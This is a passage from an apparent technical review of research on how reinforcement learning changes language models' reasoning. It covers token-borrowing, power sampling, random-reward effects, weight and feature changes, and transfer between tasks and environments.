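In the main experiment, both models read the same text as it grows, and a program compares their most likely next tokens. Where these match, the base model samples the next token from its own probabilities. Where they differ, the program inserts the trained model's most likely token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH500 problems, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

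These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% comes to about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. Small improvements at many decisive points multiply over the course of an answer. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so an early substitution can change everything after it. In one successful answer, the text had just reached the total 404 + 405 = 809 when the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the base model finished the sentence with a reminder to avoid double-counting.

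### The first word and the later ones

Every answer written with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. When the researchers forced the base model to start with "Alright" and gave it no further help, pass@1 rose to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. On its own, the base model tended to begin with "To" or "Assistant". "Assistant" looks like a continuation of the chat format, so "Alright" may help partly by getting the model to start on the problem. The 35% figure is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's own score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

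The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. To check whether this benefit came only from choosing less randomly, the researchers kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. This gave 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the borrowed tokens, so most of the later benefit depended on which tokens the trained model chose.

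The 35% and the 56% add up to the total because the researchers measured the second as the gain beyond the first. Recovery rates from separate experiments generally don't add up. Adding the 35% recovered by the opening alone to the 90.5% recovered by the full procedure would give 125.5%, because it counts the opening twice. Separate rates can also add up to less than the combined recovery. If a solution needs both a good plan and a check, either one alone may recover nothing, while the two together recover everything.

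The borrowed tokens also affect coverage. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model solved about the same share of the AIME problems, as in other comparisons of this kind, but the combination solved more:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

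The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that matched the combination's pass@1, gave only 61.5% at 256 attempts. It seems that the better choices a model learns in training can be separated from at least some of the loss of variety that comes with them. The combination takes a lot of compute because both models run at every token.

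### Checking and backtracking before training

Reasoning models are known for pausing to check their results, but this habit does not begin with reinforcement learning. According to Siyu Zhang and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found backtracking and verification in base models. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviours.

If the timing of pauses matters, adding more at fixed places should do little good. Siyu Zhang and colleagues tested this by forcing the base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a section heading straight after a formula. Pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. When they forced "Wait" into answers that opened with "Alright", it fell to 0.3%. These rules were crude, and better-timed pauses might have helped.

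Most of the borrowed tokens had no obvious connection to checking. The researchers examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the substitutions were ordinary words, many of which only changed the style, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and 12% were mathematical typesetting. Openings, pauses and the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-checking") made up less than 3%. The experiment does not show which of the roughly 240 substitutions in a successful answer mattered.

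The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training has made a difference. Given one position where the base and trained models' probabilities differ greatly and one where they don't, the base model is less certain at the first about 95% of the time. However, its uncertainty doesn't show which token to write there.

### Sampling from a sharper base model

If training only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to get the same result without training, by sampling more heavily from the answers that the base model already considers likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. They replaced the base model's probability p(y) for a complete answer y with

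$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

and set α to 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely. This is a different kind of sharpening from the ideal policy in the theory of reinforcement learning, which favours answers that earn a reward. Power sampling uses no information about correctness, so it can help only if the base model tends to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

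Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers, one beginning with A that has a probability of 40% and two beginning with B that have 30% each. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent first chooses between A at 40% and B at 60%, and picks A about 16% of the time. Power sampling compares the complete answers and picks A about 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore steer a model away from a first step that looks promising but leads only to mediocre continuations.

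A program cannot list every possible answer to work out the new probabilities exactly. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. The model writes a draft y. The program picks a position at random, has the model rewrite everything from there on to get y′, and accepts the new version with probability

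$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current draft is y. The program extends the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten rewrites at each stage. On MATH500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO trained only on mathematics:

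| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and did slightly better on programming. At large numbers of attempts on MATH500, it kept the base model's coverage, whereas GRPO's coverage fell below the base model's. But lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Researchers who sample the base model at a poorly chosen temperature will therefore credit training with gains they could have had without training.

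The largest gap in favour of power sampling overstates the method's advantage, because GRPO evidently made the model worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 21.3% on HumanEval before GRPO, 13.4% after it, and 73.2% with power sampling.

On harder problems, power sampling did not reproduce the effect of training. Siyu Zhang and colleagues used the same exponent and number of rewrites on their own models, and compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely token gave 13.3%. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base,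 power sampling slightly lowered accuracy in both years tested.

Long answers seem to be part of the problem. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%, and the share with no final answer from 12% to 22%. A language model can give a high probability to repetitive text, so a likely answer isn't always a good one. The approximation may also have been worse because the blocks were longer. The researchers divided a limit of 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks of 512 tokens each, up from 192, with the same ten rewrites.

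Better samplers may narrow the gap. Hong Guo, Nianhui Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the original method wastes effort by choosing where to rewrite at random, because the sharpened distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler that did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 comparisons on MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. These comparisons don't explain the failure on AIME, which they didn't include.

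### When random rewards raise scores

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model even when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, says that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that rewarding format alone or rewarding wrong answers also produced gains in Qwen2.5-Math models. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

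This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. If the advantage doesn't depend on what the model wrote, training raises the probability of each kind of answer as often as it lowers it, and the average change to the weights is zero. Rulin Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability and can affect common and rare tokens differently. If the limit allows an increase of a fifth, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while the limit for a token at 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards would then tend to favour what the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to help it.

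Another explanation is contamination: the test problems may have been in the model's pre-training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers.

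Neither explanation is settled. *Checking the Checkers* cites work which found that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the competing studies used different prompts, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can substantially change a Qwen-Math model's starting score. The paper also argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are, which would make it resemble a change in temperature. Karan and Du gained 19.4 points on the same model and benchmark by sampling at a low temperature, close to the 21.4 points gained from random rewards. The studies differ in their settings, so the match may be a coincidence.

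*Probe with Participation Trophies* shows that the prompt can matter even when neither the problem nor the reward contains anything useful. When an OLMo 2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In another experiment, two versions of OLMo 2 were trained on identical text with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

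Correct rewards are still useful, since they produced larger gains than random ones and worked where random ones failed. But these results make a higher score for a Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark poor evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

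Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends partly on how the models store numbers. Their 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of less than half that. Some of the weights counted as unchanged may therefore have moved slightly during training.

Few weights seem to change mainly because the model trains on its own text. Rejection fine-tuning, which also uses the model's own text, left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another. Preference training on text unlike the model's own changed more than 90% of them. Removing the penalty for distance from the reference model made almost no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that text to which the model already assigns high probability requires less adjustment.

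They also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models matched or beat the originals and ended up with almost identical weights. Choosing which weights to update required a complete run, so this doesn't show that anyone could have identified them in advance. Runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

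Reinforcement learning changes weights in nearly all layers, and the changes span almost every direction available in each weight matrix. Yet training only a rank-1 adapter, or even just 13 numbers, can also produce a large gain. Because very different changes to the weights can produce similar improvements, the number of changed weights is a poor estimate of how much a model learned.

### Attention heads that come and go

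In *Thinking Sparks!*, Yein Park, Minbyul Jeong and Jaewoo Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the separate units within a model's attention layers. They measured how strongly each connection between components affected the output, and called the set of most important connections a circuit. They counted a head as "emergent" if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. The base model already had these heads, but training made them matter more for the task.

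In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning steadily added heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, fewer heads joined, many later dropped out, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Yein Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which the model tries components and keeps those that help. The shared timing is consistent with their interpretation, but it would also arise if better answers happened to use more of those heads.

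They tested whether the heads mattered by removing or weakening some of them, with mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1, removing the "reasoning heads" lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-weight version, removing them raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%. Halving the strength of heads that emerged under GRPO cut AIME 2024 accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3% but raised MATH accuracy from 56% to 63%. The heads evidently affect performance, but these tests don't establish that they form a new reasoning mechanism. The method also compared the typical openings of reasoning models with those of base models, so some heads may reflect a difference in wording.

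### Following the same features through training

The activity inside a network is hard to read directly, because each number in it usually takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the common "top-k" form, it calculates

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

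where x is the activity at one layer for one token, and z says how strongly each dictionary item, or feature, is present. TopK sets all but the k largest values to zero. Training adjusts the W matrices and the b terms so that the reconstruction x̂ is as close to x as possible. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on activations from the base model and every saved checkpoint of a GRPO run, so that they could track each feature through training. This is hard to do with separately trained autoencoders because they number their features differently. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

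About ten features changed substantially, mostly near the output. The ones that strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical typesetting and the breaks between steps, while the ones that weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The scores show the same emphasis on form. Du and colleagues graded each answer strictly, requiring the answer markers that the reward demanded, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format:

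| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short GRPO run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base model with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

In one example, the base model got the correct answer, 7, but left out the markers, so it received no credit. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the markers. In the last row, the researchers produced this improvement without training, by adding the strengthened features directly to the base model's activity. The differences in lenient accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

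When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model in the same comparison. Lenient grading ignores the markers, so this is evidence that training improved problem-solving as well as presentation. The short run had seemed to level off only because its learning rate was shrinking towards zero, and stopping there would have wrongly suggested that training taught only formatting.

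Du and colleagues also found a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the base model produced only about 6 of the 34 points that training added. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. Training may have taught the model to keep a calculation going, which is harder to reproduce by strengthening features than a change of format.

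To see whether the base model could already solve the newly solved problems, the researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token and got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each, it solved all 29. This is clear evidence of sharpening on those problems, but they were not hard for the base model, which solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The test also gives no direct evidence about the gain from longer training, which was found in a different model.

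### Whether few changes mean nothing new

A small change to a system can make a large difference in what it can do. For example, if a program stops after the first of several nested functions, changing one line could let it solve a class of problems it had always failed. The string model that learned to combine functions may have changed in a similar way.

The token-replacement study has a similar limit. The trained model reads the whole text so far before it supplies a token, so the 4% of tokens it supplies can reflect any skill it gained in training. A chess master could likewise win a beginner's game by overriding a few moves, but this wouldn't show that the beginner could have found them. The autoencoder could also miss changes, because its dictionary left about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and because a new procedure could use familiar features in a new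 order without creating a new feature.

Large changes prove just as little. Supervised fine-tuning alters most of a model's weights, even when it mainly teaches a way of writing.

These experiments are more useful for testing simpler explanations of a gain. Putting worked examples in the prompt is another cheap change, and Du and colleagues tried it too. The recovery rates vary greatly with the benchmark:

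| Change to the base model | Benchmark | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt (Du and colleagues) | GSM8K | 97% |
| Worked examples in the prompt (Du and colleagues) | MATH500 | 36% |
| Low temperature (Karan and Du) | MATH500 | 67% |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | MATH500 | 87% |
| Power sampling (Siyu Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B) | MATH500 | 18% |
| Power sampling (Siyu Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B) | AIME 2022–2024 | 0% |
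| "Alright" as the first word (Siyu Zhang and colleagues) | AIME 2022–2025 | 35% |

The models and starting conditions differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But when the same researchers used the same method on an easier and a harder benchmark, it recovered less of the gain on the harder one. A trainer can make all of these changes to a base model in a few hours, before deciding how much of a gain needs a deeper explanation. The gain they don't recover could still be a kind of sharpening that none of these methods imitates, so it needs testing on unfamiliar tasks.

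## Testing whether gains carry over to other tasks

If reinforcement learning gives a model a general skill, the model should also improve on tasks it never practised. Researchers call this improvement "transfer". When a model does worse than before on a task, they call it "forgetting". One training run can produce both, and an average over many benchmarks can hide both.

### Near and distant tasks

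A test task can differ from the training problems a little or a great deal:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the problems | Train on old competition problems and test on this year's |
| The difficulty | Train on two nested functions and test on five |
| The rules | Train on a card game where a king counts as 10 and test with the king as 13 |
| The subject | Train on mathematics and test on medicine or programming |
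| The environment | Train in an online shop and test in a simulated laboratory |

Practice at combining string functions carried over to the Countdown number puzzle, and practice at recalling one collection of facts carried over to others, but in each case the new task required much the same skill as the practised one. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence for generalisation after reinforcement learning comes from new cases in a familiar setting, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon.

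To credit a gain to reinforcement learning, researchers need to train a second copy of the same base model by supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. Ideally both copies learn from text of similar origin, because otherwise the comparison also measures the influence of a teacher. Researchers should include several test tasks that are very different from the training problems, and report losses as well as gains. They also need to measure the base model's starting score without penalising it for the format of its answers.

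### When only the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts images, on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", while the test required "left", "right" and similar words. The prompt always stated the current rule.

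The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO, which started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. These are the success rates under the changed rules, counted per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
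| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped in all four cases, though only by about three points in the card game. A model that kept answering "northeast" when the rule required "slightly right" would fail almost every step, so the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably doesn't mean that the model forgot how to navigate. It is still a failure to apply a stated rule, but it is weak evidence about performance on a different subject.

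Repeated training on the same examples may explain much of the decline after supervised fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on three tasks: tracing how a genetic variant leads to disease, choosing a drug target and predicting what a protein does. They tested each model on molecular pathways, a disease or a species that was not in its training data. On the genetic task, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights improved on familiar pathways from about 68% accuracy after one pass through the training examples to 90% after 16. Its accuracy on unfamiliar pathways peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% by the 32nd.

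More examples did not have this effect. When Fesser and colleagues made a single pass through the protein data and increased the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000, the smaller model's score on unfamiliar species rose from 0.11 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect. A researcher who compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning that makes many passes over a small set of worked solutions will therefore make fine-tuning look worse than it has to.

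Reinforcement learning from a strong supervised checkpoint raised accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about 5 points. In the protein task, the larger model's score on unfamiliar species rose by about 0.08 from the first reinforcement learning checkpoint to the best one. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes. The model was still doing the task it had trained on, so this is fairly near transfer, although a new species or pathway can involve different biology as well as different wording.

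### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether gains in one subject transfer to others. They first tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because the public models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison.

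They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO from the final answers alone, and the other learned to reproduce correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over four benchmarks of each type:

| Benchmarks | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
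| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues print 60.0 instead of 51.0 in the middle row, but their four separate scores average 51.0.

Much of the gain in that row comes from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting score looks too low, because another group measured 54.3% for the same base model on ACPBench. The lower figure probably reflects the prompt or the way a program extracted the answers. Huan and colleagues use a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics. Their index for reinforcement learning is about 80%, but it would fall to about 14% if the starting score on ACPBench were 54.3%.

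As in the comparison by Morris and colleagues, the supervised copy learned from text it had not written, so part of the difference may come from the teacher rather than the rewards. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies the role of training data in the same gap, using models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised fine-tuning examples. It also cites evidence that distillation can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases.

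### The same problems, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), who also measured ACPBench again, repeated the main experiment with a second model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts per run. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 40,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B.

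These are some of the scores, in per cent (RL stands for reinforcement learning):

| Benchmark | Qwen: before | Qwen: RL | Qwen: SFT | Gemma: before | Gemma: RL | Gemma: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
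| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| WildGuardTest (handling harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

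Cheng and colleagues tested 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Some of these differences are under a point and could easily reverse in another run, but the differences on planning, tool use and common sense are much larger.

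Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pre-trained, while Gemma-3-12B-IT already followed instructions, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to give an orderly answer, which Gemma could already do. Gemma also learned much less from the training, gaining 2.5 points on AIME 2024 while Qwen gained almost 19.

These results weaken the simple contrast between the two methods. With Qwen, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning by 30 points on AIME 2024 and by 9 on GPQA-Diamond, which lies outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues had reported small gains from reinforcement learning on IFEval and HaluEval, but Cheng and colleagues, using the same base model and problem collection, found losses of almost 7 points on each. Differences in training settings and test procedures were evidently enough to reverse the conclusion.

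Supervised fine-tuning still caused broader damage, making Gemma worse on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen worse on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen was damaged less because its teacher came from the same model family, so the teacher's solutions were closer to what Qwen would have written itself.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's reinforcement learning raised its score on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 23.6% to 30.2%. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition, also rose to 46.2%, but its scores on tool use and instruction-following fell slightly further.

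### Coverage on tasks outside the training

Cheng and colleagues also compared coverage, with 1,024 attempts at each problem:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
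| GPQA-Diamond | 100% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 34% | 51% | 16% | 30% |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, which fits the findings of Yue and colleagues. The individual AIME changes are weak evidence, though. Qwen's coverage fell on the 2024 contest because the trained model never solved two problems that the base model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one of them three times and the other once. Its coverage rose on the 2025 contest because of two other problems, one of which the trained model solved only once.

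BoxNet, a puzzle in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is more interesting because the models had trained only on mathematics. Of the 100 puzzles, Gemma solved 14 that it had failed before training and failed none that it had previously solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests. On one of those 14 puzzles, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts and the trained model succeeded 749 times. The rule of three puts the base model's success rate on that puzzle below about 0.3%, so the improvement was at least 250-fold.

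Cheng and colleagues compared one plan from each model for that puzzle. Both plans were in the required data format, so formatting doesn't explain the difference between them. The base model delivered only the red box. The trained model delivered all three boxes, including a blue one that it first had to move to a neighbouring square.

Gemma's single-attempt success rate nevertheless fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. The trained model gave 2,819 fewer correct answers than the original on the 16 puzzles that both solved, and gave 1,011 correct answers on the 14 new ones. It could solve more puzzles but was less reliable on those the original could already solve, the reverse of what usually happens in mathematics.

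### Fewer strategies, some of them unfamiliar

Cheng and colleagues sorted answers by strategy to find out whether training had changed how the model solved problems. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen before and after reinforcement learning. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main method in every answer and then grouped the descriptions without information on which version of Qwen had produced each answer. A second model checked the labels. Two answers counted as using the same strategy if they differed only in notation or in mistakes along the way.

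The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 0.38 to 0.78). One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight sorted the numbers and searched among neighbours, six compared pairs one by one and two used another kind of sorting. All 16 of the trained model's answers used the first method.

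In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One programming question involved finding places where two patterns of letters occur near each other. The base model always compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search through a sorted list.

Sixteen samples are too few to show that such a strategy is new. A method that the base model uses in 10% of its answers will be missing from a set of 16 almost one time in five. If one strategy per question appeared only once among the 16 samples, we would expect about 6% of fresh answers from the base model to use a strategy missing from those 16. Some of the 12.7% is therefore probably due to chance.

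### How practice on one problem can help or harm another

Cheng and colleagues propose a theory that could explain why the same training helps some tasks and harms others. It divides each answer into a choice of strategy and the work of carrying it out. Training favours strategies that succeed on the training problems, and the preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. For a new problem x′, the chance of choosing strategy z after t steps of training is

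$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)} \right]^{c(x',\, x_i)}$$

Here π₀ is the base model's probability of choosing the strategy, x₁ to xₙ are the training problems, and c measures how much the model's internal representation of the new problem overlaps with its representation of a training problem. The fraction shows how much training has raised or lowered the strategy's probability on a training problem. If the overlap is 0, that change does not affect the strategy's probability on the new problem.

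Suppose a model has two strategies, looking for a formula and checking every case. Training on a single problem that rewards the formula raises the chance of trying it there from 50% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by 9. On a new problem, the base model tries the formula 40% of the time. If the overlap is 1, the odds on the new problem are also multiplied by 9, and the trained model tries the formula 86% of the time. If the overlap is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 3, the square root of 9, and the trained model tries the formula 67% of the time.

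Whether this helps depends on which strategy solves the new problem. If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 40% to 86% on problems where only the formula works, and falls from 60% to 14% on problems where only checking every case works. The model still knows how to check cases but now seldom tries.

The same mechanism can raise or lower coverage. If training continues until the model uses the formula 99.9% of the time on the training problem, it will check every case on the new problem in only 0.15% of attempts, and 16 attempts will usually all fail. But suppose another problem requires the formula, and the base model tries it there once in 10,000 attempts. The same training would raise that rate to about 9%, and coverage at 1,024 attempts would rise from 10% to nearly 100%. A large rise in coverage, like the one on BoxNet, is therefore possible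 without any new strategy.

A loss on CodeContests looks much like the harmful case. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its successful programs sorted the list first. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, every program the model wrote for this problem ran out of time. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the trained model failed to solve 22 problems that the base model had solved, while solving 12 that the base model had not.

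The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning creates new ones. It also makes the simplifying assumption that the internal descriptions of problems never change. Cheng and colleagues present their results as compatible with the theory, but they don't test it by estimating the overlaps for Qwen or Gemma and using them to predict the gains and losses in advance. Without such a test, almost any pattern of transfer could fit the theory.

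### From one environment to another

Liu and colleagues studied more distant transfer, between environments in which a model acts over many turns. They used a simulated online shop (WebShop), a text game about household chores (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld) and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, initially almost never succeeded in the laboratory, so they first fine-tuned it on a mix of expert demonstrations from the laboratory and its own attempts at the shop and the household game. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy in each environment, with three repeats.

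The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Trained in | Household game | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household game | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each copy improved greatly in the environment it trained in, but all 12 scores in other environments fell. Training on the household game lowered the laboratory score the most, although both tasks involve handling objects in rooms. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, lowered it less. Superficial resemblance between tasks therefore seems to be a poor predictor of transfer.

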